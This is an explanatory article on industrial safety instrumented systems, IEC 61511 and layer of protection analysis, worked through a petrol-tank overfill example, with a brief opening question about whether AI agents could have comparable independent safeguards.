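# Safety instrumented systems in industrial plants, and whether AI agents can have an equivalent

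## What is a safety instrumented system?

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings an industrial process to a safe condition when a measured quantity, such as pressure or level, crosses a set limit. Refineries and chemical plants run one alongside their ordinary control system, called the basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the plant at its normal operating point. The SIS may do nothing visible for years, because it is meant to act only when the BPCS or the people in charge of it have let the process go too far. Its automatic action is called a trip.

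People would like the same kind of protection for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools or machines. It would still work when the agent and its human supervisor are both wrong. Whether anyone can build it depends on conditions that process engineers have already had to define for their own equipment. The example of a storage tank shows most of these conditions.

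### A tank, a pump and two valves

A petrol tank is a simple example. A pump fills it through an inlet pipe while lorries draw from the bottom. A gauge sends the level to the BPCS, which opens or closes a control valve on the inlet pipe to hold the level near 60 per cent of the tank's height. The gauge, the BPCS and the valve together make a control loop. At 80 per cent an alarm sounds in the control room, and the operator is supposed to stop the pump. At 90 per cent a separate trip closes a second valve on the inlet pipe. If the level rises one percentage point a minute once control is lost, the operator has ten minutes after the alarm before the trip acts, and the trip then has ten minutes to stop the flow before the tank overflows. All these figures are illustrative.

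Now the gauge sticks at 55 per cent. That reading is below target, so the controller opens the control valve wider and the tank keeps filling. If the alarm takes its signal from the same gauge, it stays silent. Engineers call an event like this, which requires the trip to act, a "demand".

The SIS then acts in three steps, which Generowicz (2016), in *Functional safety*, sums up as "detect, decide, do". A level sensor separate from the stuck gauge measures 90 per cent and sends its signal to the logic solver, the controller inside the SIS. The logic solver compares the signal with the trip point and cuts the current in its output circuit. That current had been energising a small solenoid valve, which kept compressed air on the actuator of the shut-off valve. Without the current, the air escapes, a spring closes the shut-off valve and the inflow stops. The shut-off valve, together with its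 actuator and solenoid, is the final element, the part that physically acts on the process. In other trips, the final element is a circuit breaker or a motor.

"Close the inlet valve at 90 per cent" is one safety instrumented function (SIF). An SIS carries out one or more SIFs, and on a large site the same logic solver may serve many of them. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, gives the formal definitions. Its 2003 text is publicly available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1 (2003)* (2009), an identical national edition. Under these definitions, a logic solver can use relays, pneumatic devices or hydraulic devices instead of a computer, so an SIS may contain no software. Every SIF has a specified safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability.

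By definition, a basic process control system (BPCS) responds to signals from the process, the operator and other equipment to make the plant run as desired, but performs no safety instrumented function (SIF) with a claimed safety integrity level (SIL) of 1 or higher. It therefore differs from a safety instrumented system more in what engineers claim for the equipment, and then have to demonstrate, than in the kind of equipment used.

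### The safe state

A trip takes the process to its safe state, the condition in which the hazard cannot develop. The safe state is a state of the process, not of the safety equipment. For the tank, it is no inflow. This is about the easiest case there is, because a tank that nobody is filling can sit for weeks without overflowing.

Other processes are harder to bring to a safe state. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and that in some situations a safe state lasts only under continuous control. In a reactor whose contents generate their own heat, for example, shutting off the feed does not help much if the cooling stops too.

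For this reason, designers have to define the safe state of every SIF in writing before they design anything. They must also look for states that are safe alone but dangerous together, such as several vessels venting to one flare at once. The tank has a small version of this problem, because closing the inlet valve leaves the pump pushing against a blocked pipe. This can overheat the pump or raise the pressure in the line, so a careful designer would have the trip stop the pump as well.

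The same document, the safety requirements specification, gives the trip point, the expected causes and frequency of demands, and the time within which the SIS must reach the safe state. For the tank, that time must be well under ten minutes, including the time the sensor and logic solver take to respond and a large valve takes to close. The designers also have to define success, such as whether a valve that closes but leaks is good enough.

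### Failing towards shutdown

The tank's trip works by removing power, a design engineers call de-energise to trip. Its advantage is that many faults have the same effect as a real demand. If a wire breaks, or the power supply or compressed air fails, the spring closes the valve even if nobody has noticed the fault.

The drawback is the spurious trip, a shutdown when there is no real hazard. For example, a loose terminal can stop the filling of the tank. This is a nuisance for a tank, but a large continuous plant can need a long and expensive restart. The specification therefore sets a maximum rate of spurious trips, as well as how reliably the system must trip when the hazard is real.

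Some safety functions must instead be energise to trip, meaning that they need power to act. A system that drenches equipment with fire water is normally designed this way, because a power cut should not flood the plant. But such a function cannot act if it loses power, so clause 11.2.11 of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 requires three extra things wherever loss of power does not lead to the safe state: a way to detect a broken circuit, a back-up supply such as a battery, and a way to detect loss of power to the subsystem.

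De-energising protects against lost power, lost air and cut wires, but not against a valve that has rusted in place. According to Generowicz, actuated valves most commonly fail by sticking or jamming in the dangerous position. A sensor that reads low, like the tank's gauge, can also prevent the trip while every circuit has power. Programmable electronics add further faults, because a computer that fails may leave its outputs in any state.

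### Staying shut

Suppose the trip has worked and the lorries keep drawing petrol until the level falls to 89 per cent. If the valve simply followed the sensor, it would now open again. The gauge would still be stuck and the control valve still wide open, so the tank would refill to the trip point, and this cycle might repeat all night.

Once the SIS has put the process in a safe state, clause 11.2.7 requires it to keep the process there until a reset, unless the specification directs otherwise. Engineers call this latching. It gives someone a chance to find out why the level reached 90 per cent before filling starts again.

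The next clause requires a manual means of operating the final elements, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the logic solver, again unless the specification directs otherwise. An operator at the tank who sees petrol near the rim can then close the valve even if the logic solver has frozen. The button supplements the automatic trip, which must work even when nobody is watching.

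### Waiting for a demand

The level loop and the trip both measure level and move a valve, but only the trip is a safety function, partly because of how often each one acts. The loop acts continuously, so a fault in it soon shows up as a wrong level. The trip acts only on demand, so if its shut-off valve seizes in March, nobody will know until a demand comes in October, unless someone tests it in between.

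IEC 61511 distinguishes two modes of operation by the effect of a dangerous failure of the SIF. In demand mode, such a failure creates a potential hazard only if the process or the BPCS also fails. The petrol tank's trip operates in demand mode, because a seized shut-off valve does no harm while the level loop is working. In continuous mode, a dangerous failure of the SIF leads to a hazard without any other failure, unless someone acts to prevent it. If the tank had no separate trip and its safety depended entirely on the level loop, the loop would be a continuous-mode safety function and its designers would have to build it to that standard.

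The boundary depends partly on how often demands occur. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the continuous-mode criteria will normally be appropriate when demands come more than once a year. A protection that has to act every week is doing a large part of the control. Another note describes safety instrumented control systems, which perform continuous-mode functions, as rare in the process industries and as special cases that need individual design. Nearly everything that plant engineers know about trips therefore concerns devices that seldom have to act.

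### The layers around a process

The trip is one of several safeguards. Figure 9 of IEC 61511-1 shows them as rings around the process, and the table below lists them from the innermost ring outward, using the tank as the example.

| Layer | What the figure lists | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | The process itself | A small pump, so that the level can rise only slowly |
| Control and monitoring | BPCS, process alarms, operator supervision | The loop that holds the level at 60 per cent |
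| Prevention | Mechanical protection, alarms with operator corrective action, safety instrumented control and prevention systems | The operator stopping the pump at 80 per cent; the trip at 90 per cent |
| Mitigation | Mechanical mitigation, safety instrumented control and mitigation systems, operator supervision | A wall around the tank to hold a spill; a vapour detector that starts a foam system |
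| Plant emergency response | Evacuation procedures | Clearing the site |
| Community emergency response | Emergency broadcasting | Warning the neighbours |

In the standard, prevention lowers the frequency of a hazardous event, and mitigation lowers its consequences. An SIS can do either. The trip on the inlet valve prevents the spill, whereas a foam system that starts when vapour is detected reduces the consequences of a spill that has already happened. Alarms appear twice in the figure, first as plain monitoring and then as prevention, where they are paired with corrective action by the operator because an alarm alone doesn't prevent anything.

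The rings are in order of preference. The introduction to the standard puts inherently safe process design first and uses protective systems for whatever risk remains. For example, if the pump cannot deliver more petrol than the tank can hold, the tank cannot overflow, so no protective system is needed to shut the pump off.

The rings may not be separate in a real plant, even though the drawing shows them that way and protection layers are defined as independent. At the tank, a single stuck gauge disabled two rings, the control loop and the alarm. Much of the standard covers what engineers must keep separate to prevent this.

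### Where the standards came from

Trips are much older than the rules for them. According to Generowicz, engineers after the Second World War built them from simple pneumatic, hydraulic or hardwired electrical circuits, and could work out completely how a fault would affect such a circuit. Electronic and programmable devices entered safety functions in the 1970s. Nobody could list all the ways these devices might fail, and their faults could stay hidden for years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive issued guidelines on programmable systems in 1987, and the American automation society ISA published its standard S84 in 1996.

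The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then produced IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry. Generowicz dates it to 1998, while Derbyshire, in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, dates it to 2000. They differ because the part on software is dated 1998 and the part on hardware 2000. IEC 61511 followed in 2003 for the process industries. Generowicz treats it as the international adoption of S84, and Derbyshire treats it as a derivative of IEC 61508. Both are partly right, though the standard's own scope clause describes it as the process-sector implementation of IEC 61508.

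Manufacturers who want to sell a sensor or logic solver as fit for safety use follow IEC 61508, while the people who design, assemble and run the SIS at a plant follow IEC 61511. IEC 61511 also covers trip logic written in restricted languages, in which an engineer sets a few parameters or joins ready-made blocks. Safety software written in a general-purpose language such as C falls under IEC 61508. IEC 61511 doesn't specify who is responsible for meeting each requirement or which SIL a particular application needs.

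The second edition of IEC 61511-1 came out in February 2016 and was amended in 2017, and ISA (2018) adopted it as the American standard. Its scope includes chemicals, oil and gas, pulp and paper, pharmaceuticals, food and beverages, and non-nuclear power generation. The main revisions included requirements to assess security risks and manage changes, and fuller rules for treating the BPCS as a protection layer. This edition is still current, because the complete set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 contains it.

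IEC 61508 is closer to being revised. Its second edition dates from April 2010. The IEC (2026) catalogue entry for Part 1 of the third edition shows the final vote closing on 13 November 2026 and the text still in development. Parts 2 and 3 are at the same stage. There was no sign of publication by early December, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. The new Part 1 will clarify how artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology, falls within its scope. It will do the same for human factors and security. According to the entry, the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and Part 1 refers to outside guidance for the rest.

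## How do engineers decide how much protection a trip must give?

IEC 61511 requires a SIL for every safety instrumented function, but each plant has to work out which one. *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), the official guidance to the standard, allows any method that produces a clear description of the safety functions and the performance each one needs. In many parts of the world, the preferred method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, account for the safeguards the plant already has, and require the trip to provide whatever risk reduction is still needed.

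Several chemical companies developed LOPA in the 1990s, partly to show when a trip was unnecessary. Some early standards would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given type of accident, however well other safeguards already covered it. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give this account in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. William Bridges and Arthur Dowell were also the main writers of the 2001 textbook on the method, published by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

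### The calculation

A LOPA covers one scenario at a time, meaning one starting event that leads to one consequence. The scenarios come from an earlier hazard study, in which a team goes through the plant asking what would happen if, say, the flow stopped or the level rose. For the petrol tank, the starting event is a failure of the level control loop during filling, and the consequence is an overflow.

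The team then estimates how often the starting event happens and how likely each safeguard is to fail. The second quantity is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protection fails when the plant needs it, averaged over time. Multiplying them gives the frequency of the accident without a trip. Comparing that with the frequency the company will tolerate gives the PFD the trip must achieve:

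required PFD of the trip = tolerable frequency ÷ (frequency of starting event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …)

Suppose the level loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, and the operator's response to the high-level alarm has a PFD of 0.1. Without a trip, the tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. If the company tolerates 0.00002 overflows a year, the trip needs a PFD of at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002, or one failure in 500 demands. Engineers often quote the reciprocal of the PFD, called the risk reduction factor, which here is 500.

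Both values of 0.1 are typical entries in *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, a set of slides for engineers from the consultancy Kenexis. Teams round such figures, usually up. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of IEC 61511-3, in which a plant had lost its cooling water once in 15 years and the team entered once in ten years.

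The company and its regulator decide the tolerable frequency. The Kenexis slides give a sample scale from 0.01 a year for a minor injury to 0.00001 for one death and 0.000001 for several. The tank's owner might accept one death from this scenario in a million years and estimate that one overflow in twenty would kill somebody, since the vapour has to ignite while a person is near. Dividing 0.000001 by 0.05 gives the 0.00002 a year above, or one overflow in 50,000 years. Engineers call factors such as the chance of ignition conditional modifiers.

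The required PFD then determines the SIL. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines the PFD band for each SIL as follows, and uses a separate measure for functions that work continuously.

| SIL | PFD (demand mode) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per million hours (continuous mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
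| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

A factor of 500 falls in SIL 2, but the SIL alone is too coarse to design from. A trip with a factor of 150 is also SIL 2, and it would let the tank overflow more than three times as often as the target allows. The Kenexis slides avoid this by crediting each band with only its minimum factor, which is 100 for SIL 2. Under that convention, a SIL 2 trip would miss the target by a factor of five, so the owner would need a SIL 3 trip or another layer. Without that convention, the specification has to state the 0.002 as well as the SIL, and the designers have to show by a separate calculation that their equipment achieves it.

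If the required level is SIL 4, engineers following the standard should reconsider the process design or add other protection layers, because that level is hard to reach and harder to maintain for the life of a plant.

### What counts as a layer

The multiplication is valid only for safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. CCPS lists seven core attributes of such a layer, and the table shows how they apply to the operator's response to the tank's alarm.

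| Attribute | What engineers have to show | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The layer works whatever started the event and whatever happened to the other layers | The alarm has its own level sensor, and the operator did not cause the overfill |
| Functionality | The layer can stop this accident, by itself and in time | The operator can stop the pump before the level reaches the rim |
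| Integrity | Its design and upkeep support the risk reduction claimed | The response succeeds at least nine times in ten |
| Reliability | It keeps working as intended under the stated conditions | The sensor and the sounder still work months after installation |
| Auditability | People can test it and keep records | The site runs timed drills and files the results |
| Access security | Nobody can alter or disable it without authority | Only authorised staff can move the alarm setting |
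| Management of change | Engineers review modifications before making them | A faster pump prompts a review of the 80 per cent setting |

Safeguards often fail these tests because they are incomplete. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and the vapour exploded. Regulators and fuel companies then formed the Process Safety Leadership Group, which wrote LOPA guidance for such tanks. Its consultation draft (PSLG, 2009) requires every layer to complete the same three steps as a trip, and to do so in time. An alarm layer therefore includes the level sensor, the operator, any radio link to colleagues and the pump or valve that stops the flow, and the PFD has to cover them all.

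The operator also needs enough time to respond. The Kenexis slides suggest about 20 minutes between an alarm and the hazard, which the tank just meets because the level takes 20 minutes to rise from 80 per cent to the rim. Bridges and colleagues allow each work group, such as one operating shift, to appear only once in a scenario, so the operator cannot count twice.

Relief valves, which open by themselves at high pressure, show how easily a team can define a protection layer too narrowly. Companies that pooled their data for a 2015 CCPS guideline found PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02 for the valves alone. But the chance that somebody had left a block valve in the same line closed, despite a tag meant to keep it open, was 0.01 to 0.04. According to Bridges and colleagues, the guideline committee therefore decided to assign a PFD of 0.1 to a relief valve with block valves until the site proved a low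 error rate or fitted something better than tags.

### When the layers share a sensor

The tank's figure of 0.002 assumes that the alarm and the trip can both still work after the control loop has failed. If the gauge has stuck and the alarm reads the same gauge, as in the earlier example, the alarm's PFD is 1. With the same trip, the tank then overflows 0.1 × 1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 times a year, ten times the target.

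In the simplest form of LOPA, PSLG gives no credit to any layer that shares an element with the starting event. This rule is somewhat strict, because the loop can also fail through its controller or valve, in which case the alarm would still sound. If sensor faults cause half of the loop's failures, a more detailed calculation gives 5.5 times the target instead of ten times.

Connecting the trip to the same gauge weakens protection far more. Sensor faults occur 0.05 times a year, and each time the controller keeps filling the tank while the alarm and the trip both receive a normal reading, so nothing automatic stops the flow. The tank overfills once in 20 years instead of once in 50,000, which is 2,500 times the target rate, even if the trip's logic solver and shut-off valve never fail. *IS/IEC 61511-2* describes this arrangement, a single level sensor that fails low, as a reason for giving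 the trip its own sensor.

The 50 per cent share is an assumed round number. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) gives an example in which the sensor has 3.5 dangerous failures per million hours, the controller 1.5 and the valve 5. At that sensor failure rate, the shared gauge would cause about 0.03 overfills a year, still about 1,500 times the target.

### Limits on credit for the control system

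Plants put many protective functions into the basic process control system (BPCS) because it is already installed and measures the process. IEC 61511 lets engineers credit these functions with some risk reduction, within three limits.

Under clause 8.2.2, engineers may not assume that dangerous failures of the BPCS start a given event less often than 0.00001 times an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this minimum comes to 0.0876 times, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round the yearly rate to 0.1. In the last column of the SIL table, the hourly rate appears as ten per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 1 in continuous mode. Assuming a lower rate would mean crediting the BPCS with the performance of a safety system when nobody has designed, tested or managed it as one. The minimum applies to the whole loop, so a team cannot get below it by counting only the sensor's failures.

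Engineers complain about this clause in almost every LOPA, according to Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member of the ISA committee on the standard since 1994. He agrees that it is pessimistic, since it implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten such failures a year, and few plants do. He defends the figure because it also has to account for what people do. An operator can leave a loop in manual, and plants often alter control loops without the formal review required for a trip. A company that wants to use a better figure has to prove it, and may have to design the loop to IEC 61511.

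When the BPCS acts as a protection layer, clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition caps its risk reduction factor at 10. A higher factor would again fall in the SIL 1 range. By the same reasoning, under *IS/IEC 61511-2*, claiming a risk reduction factor above 10 for an operator's response to an alarm brings the whole chain under the standard, from the sensor through the human response to the equipment the operator uses.

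Clause 9.3.4 allows only one BPCS layer to count in a scenario if a BPCS failure starts the event, and two if something else does. At the tank, the failed level loop is the starting event, so an alarm displayed through the BPCS is the one layer that can count. A further BPCS function that stopped the pump at 85 per cent would still be useful, but it would not count. It could count alongside the alarm if the starting event were a delivery routed to the wrong tank by someone.

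The limit exists because all these functions usually run on the same processor. If two BPCS layers each have a PFD of 0.1 and the shared processor fails on one demand in 1,000, together they fail on roughly 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.011 of demands. That reduces risk by a factor of about 90, close to the 100 credited under LOPA. Three layers would fail on about 0.002 of demands, a factor of 500 instead of the credited 1,000, and adding more layers could never raise the factor above 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but Marszal reports the same pattern from fault tree analysis, a more detailed method that models shared parts explicitly. In the Kenexis podcast, he explains that two layers sharing only a processor can reach 100 but not 1,000.

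Clause 9.3.5 requires even the two permitted layers to be separate enough to justify their credit. Marszal's rule of thumb is that they may share only the processor, so each needs its own sensor, input card, output card and final element. A backup controller does not help, because it takes over only if the system detects that the main controller has failed, and the two have parts and firmware in common.

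### Rarer accidents, not smaller ones

A LOPA estimates how often an accident will happen. The tank's trip would have to act about once a century and would fail on one in 500 of those occasions, so an owner with 500 identical tanks should expect one overflow a century from this scenario. The trip would not reduce the amount of petrol spilled in that overflow.

Other measures, such as a wall around the tank (a dike or bund) or a smaller inventory, limit the size of the accident, which also changes the calculation. On the sample scale in the Kenexis slides, reducing the worst outcome from one death to a severe injury raises the tolerable frequency tenfold. A similar reduction at the tank would cut the trip's required factor from 500 to 50, which is SIL 1.

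A passive measure has to suit the consequence it is meant to limit, though. PSLG's final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, gives a bund no credit against an explosion, because the vapour cloud spreads beyond it. The bund may still keep petrol out of the groundwater. The owner would do better to address the explosion risk by storing less petrol, filling more slowly or moving people further away.

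### Criticism of the method

Much of the criticism concerns the inputs. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that British fuel sites had submitted to the Health and Safety Executive. For the same kind of accident, the total frequency of starting events ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year, a factor of 50,000. Differences in how often sites fill their tanks can hardly explain so wide a range. The studies usually gave alarm responses a PFD of 0.1, copied from the standard without evidence, and only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

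Bridges and colleagues reply that LOPA was only meant to be right to within an order of magnitude, and that the fault lies with users who pick values from a list and then neither check nor maintain them. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic but a weaker one of the results, because few plants have the records to check their values against. In the same paper, they estimate that sites should report 20 to 100 near misses for every actual loss but report about two.

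The errors can make a plant look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so engineers cannot correct a LOPA by adding a standard margin. The Chemical Engineer's *Limits of LOPA* points out that multiplying several cautious figures gives a very cautious answer. Bridges and colleagues also object to teams that assume the worst outcome every time, such as a complete pipe rupture whenever the metal gets too cold, when perhaps one case in 50 or 100 would end that way. Casey's *Limitations and misuse of LOPA*, however, finds that conditional modifiers for how long people are exposed lead teams to underestimate the risk.

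Missing scenarios are harder to spot than poor figures. If a calculation includes control failures but omits misrouted deliveries, and the two are equally frequent and guarded against by the same layers, the true overflow frequency is double the calculated one, even though no entry in the calculation looks wrong. None of the 15 British studies described how its team had searched for starting events. Chambers and Pearson reviewed a later round of studies and found that some had left out causes already known to dominate this type of accident. They recommend a systematic search for causes before the LOPA begins. They expect a tank overfill to have three to five important causes, so the search need not be long.

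The sharpest objections are to counting operators' actions as protection. In one study that Chambers and Pearson reviewed, one operator read a tank's level and a second checked it by dipping the tank. The team gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied them to get one in a million. Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive regard 0.001 as very low even for one person, and two colleagues on the same site tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check may add little. Bridges and colleagues accept the general point, and think human action can count as a layer of protection only if the site tests it as it would test a valve. Most of the companies they deal with have no programme for this.

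A different complaint is that companies use LOPA too much. *The Endless “Do Loop” of LOPA* (Wincek and Leitner, 2022) describes teams that apply it to scenarios they have already judged qualitatively, because they believe a number will settle the matter. Bridges and colleagues also treat LOPA as one option among several, and they rule it out where layers are not independent. In those cases, engineers need a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent a gauge or processor shared between layers as a single part.

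## What must be kept separate from the control system?

The petrol tank's trip could reduce the risk by a factor of 500 only while it had its own sensor, logic and valve. IEC 61511 sets design rules for this kind of separation, most of them in clause 11.2. They allow a trip to share equipment with the control system only if engineers show that the sharing could not keep the trip from working.

### The separation clauses

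Clause 11.2.4 of the 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, lets a company either build its whole BPCS to the safety standard or make the BPCS separate and independent "to the extent that" the SIS keeps its integrity. Hardly any company wants the first option because, as Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast, every set point change would then need the same formal review as a change to a trip, and most plants could not run that way.

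The words "to the extent that" mean that separation is judged by its results. The notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange operating information. They also allow the BPCS to use SIS devices, provided a BPCS failure cannot compromise a safety function.

Clause 11.2.2 covers an SIS that also does non-safety work. A note to the clause defines adequate independence as meaning that neither a failure of a non-safety function nor programming access to it can cause a dangerous failure of a SIF. Programming access matters because it can cause such a failure even when every component is working. At the tank, an engineer who opens the program to tidy up a display could change the 90 per cent trip point by mistake.

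Equipment that could disable a SIF counts as part of the SIS and has to meet the highest SIL among the functions it can affect. Marszal gives the example of switches that show whether a shut-off valve has closed. Plants often wire these switches into the SIS, where the logic solver raises an alarm if the valve's position does not match the command. The alarm is not part of the trip, so designers keep its wiring and logic separate from the trip's. If a fault in the alarm could still disable a SIL 2 trip, they have to design and test the alarm as SIL 2 equipment.

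Clause 11.2.10 is stricter. A device may not serve both a SIF and the BPCS if its failure would disrupt control and so create a demand on that SIF, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. A single fault in such a device, like the tank's shared gauge, would create the demand and might also disable the SIF's response. The trip's own sensor may still send its reading to a control room screen, because the screen does not operate any valve.

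The 2016 edition kept this structure. Clause 11.2.4, as Marszal quotes it, now puts the requirement on the SIS, which must be separate and independent from the BPCS to the extent that its safety integrity is not compromised. Other changes have more practical effect. Generowicz reports a new requirement to verify that non-safety functions do not interfere with the safety functions alongside them, and describes poor separation as a widespread problem. Derbyshire says the edition also drops the rule that each field device must have its own wiring to the logic solver.

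### Sensors, valves and wiring

Two sensors can fail together even if they have no parts in common. Many instruments sense the process through a small opening called a tap. Marszal points out that two flow transmitters with separate taps can both plug, because the same fluid runs past both. The deposits that block a relief valve may also block the SIS sensors. Moving the taps further apart does little to prevent this. Sensors that measure in different ways may help more, and the standard requires engineers to consider such diversity when they assess their protection layers. A float and a radar sensor in the petrol tank would not stick for the same mechanical reason, although somebody could still calibrate both against the wrong tank height.

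A trip that closes the ordinary control valve costs less than one with its own valve, but it fails if the control valve has jammed open, which may be why the tank is overfilling. Trips do often share shut-off valves with each other. In a fired heater, a furnace that heats fluid inside tubes, high fuel pressure, low fuel pressure and low air flow each trigger a trip that closes the same fuel valves. If those trips are SIL 2, SIL 1 and SIL 3, as in one of Marszal's examples, the valves have to meet SIL 3. A jammed fuel valve would disable all three trips, so analysts cannot count them as independent layers in the same LOPA scenario.

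The 2003 rule on dedicated wiring already had exceptions, including one for a digital bus (a cable that carries messages from many devices) that was reliable enough for the SIFs using it. Derbyshire expects dropping the rule to have little effect, because engineers have not normally included this wiring in their failure calculations. That argument is weak, because it shows only that the calculated figure will stay the same. A broken wire shuts the tank's inlet valve, but a faulty bus might keep delivering an old reading that looks normal. The Bureau of Indian Standards text does require the failure calculation to include dangerous communication failures.

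### Power, processors and networks

A shared power supply is fairly harmless to a de-energise-to-trip function like the tank's, but much more serious for a fire-water system that needs power to act. Controllers in the same room are also exposed to the same fires, heat and electrical interference, regardless of how their trips work.

Control systems often keep a backup processor on hot standby, and vendors may call the pair redundant. But the backup earns no extra credit in a LOPA, for reasons given in a note to clause 9.3.5 of the 2016 edition. The two processors share firmware, a back plane (the board they plug into), diagnostics and the mechanism that switches between them. If the main processor freezes while the diagnostics still report it as healthy, the standby never takes over, even though it works.

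In the safety controllers that Marszal describes, several processors run the full program continuously, compare their results and vote, so a single wrong answer shows up as a disagreement. He considers this unrealistic for control loops, whose continuously varying outputs are hard to compare from one cycle to the next. A hot standby is still useful, because it keeps the plant running through the faults the system detects. Voting can't catch an error in the program itself, because processors that run the same faulty program will agree on the wrong answer.

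The SIS and the BPCS usually exchange data over a network or a simple link, mostly from the SIS to the BPCS so that operators can see what the trips are doing. Kenexis says the BPCS also routinely sends the SIS bypasses, which temporarily disable a trip, and resets, which let the process restart. Under the 2003 text, no failure of the link may stop the SIS from reaching the safe state. If the BPCS has to send safety information, the SIS should accept it only for specific variables, with a check that the right selection has arrived. If a BPCS fault could bypass a trip, the BPCS itself becomes safety related.

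### Engineering workstations and people

Engineers write the trip program on a workstation, usually a Windows computer, and load it into the logic solver from there. Someone at that computer can change or delete every trip at once. The standard therefore requires that no workstation failure can stop the SIS from working. Under the standard, this may mean disconnecting the workstation during normal operation.

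According to Marszal, this surprises many companies that use general-purpose controllers. A controller's safety manual should explain whether the workstation may stay connected. If the manufacturer doesn't confirm that it may, he recommends that engineers unplug it after every program change and then test all of the controller's functions, not just the part they changed.

Some controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks new programs while it is in the "run" position. This is a good barrier where the controller is a short walk away. Marszal describes gas fields where someone might have to drive for an hour to reach the switch, through an area where the gas contains 10 to 20 per cent hydrogen sulphide, which is immediately dangerous at 100 parts per million. In his experience, companies increasingly worry more about sending a person there than about leaving the controller open to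 remote changes, although attackers reached a safety controller through its engineering workstation in 2017.

One person's mistake can affect both systems even if they share no equipment. If a technician calibrates both of the tank's level sensors with the same faulty instrument, both may read low. A designer who misunderstands how fast the tank fills may make the same mistake in the control program and the safety trip. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures for the two systems, and preferably separate design teams.

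The rules for checking the work are firmer. The 2016 edition requires safety audits by an independent person (Derbyshire) and an independent assessment before anyone modifies the SIS (Generowicz). Independent checkers can find an error that two designs share, but only if they do more than confirm that each design matches its own specification.

### Four arrangements

The 61508 Association describes four ways of arranging the controllers, from the most separate to the least.

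| Arrangement | Logic solvers | Connection | Engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate, often from different suppliers | None | Separate |
| Interfaced | Separate | A simple data link, typically one whose messages cannot pass on to other networks | Separate |
| Integrated | Separate | A common network | Separate or shared |
| Common | One, sometimes with different processors inside it for control and safety | Within the unit; the input and output modules may share a rack | Usually shared |

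Air-gapped systems were the traditional design. By 2017, integrated systems were becoming more usual and common ones were still rare.

Integrating the control and safety systems has some advantages. When two suppliers build them, people tend to assume that the designs share no weaknesses, and perhaps nobody checks whether both contain the same component. A single supplier has to address shared weaknesses openly, typically by using different hardware and software in each system, and an outside body certifies the result. An integrated system also keeps its logic solvers separate, so the owner can still put them in different rooms. Some common controllers are better at detecting their own faults.

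However, the Association lists five reasons for separation, and only the first is about equipment failing together. Separation also leaves engineers free to change the BPCS, makes the SIS easier to validate, improves security and reduces the amount of analysis. The freedom to change the BPCS matters a lot because plants change their control programs far more often than their trips. In a common controller, control and safety code may run on the same processor, so even a routine change could affect a trip.

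Security risk increases with each step towards integrating the SIS with the control system. The owner of an integrated system can put the SIS behind its own firewall, but a workstation shared by both systems must connect to both sides of that firewall. If the two systems share a controller, there is no boundary between them to protect.

Certification addresses some of these objections, but it covers the product, not the plant. A certificate cannot show that different people wrote the control and trip programs, or that the site keeps its passwords secret. The Association accepts that a common controller may need significant extra technical and organisational measures. Marszal sees virtually no reason to combine the two systems. For a plant with room for two controllers, separation seems the safer default, because the owner of a common controller has to prove after each change that the trip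 functions are still independent of the control functions, which is fairly obvious when they run in separate boxes.

### The operator and the stop button

The trip has to act without the operator, but a SIF can still depend on a person in one indirect way. When the SIS detects a fault in itself, the plan may be for an operator to respond to an alarm by closing a valve. Clause 11.3 of the 2003 text then counts the alarm as part of the SIS, so the alarm has to be independent of the BPCS.

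The manual stop in clause 11.2.8 must also be independent of the safety system's own controller. Marszal traces the clause's wording to a story he heard from Vic Maggioli, a former DuPont engineer who chaired the ISA committee on trips, though he admits the story may be apocryphal. In the 1980s, a blocked toilet overflowed above a room full of control cabinets. Water dripped into a programmable controller and switched on all its outputs. The plant's trips worked by cutting power, which nothing could now do, so the engineers tore out the wires by hand.

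The cleanest design puts a switch in the wire between the logic solver's output and the valve. Turning the switch cuts power to the valve, whatever the logic solver is doing. A second set of contacts signals to the logic solver that the switch has been turned, so it can bring the rest of the process to a matching state.

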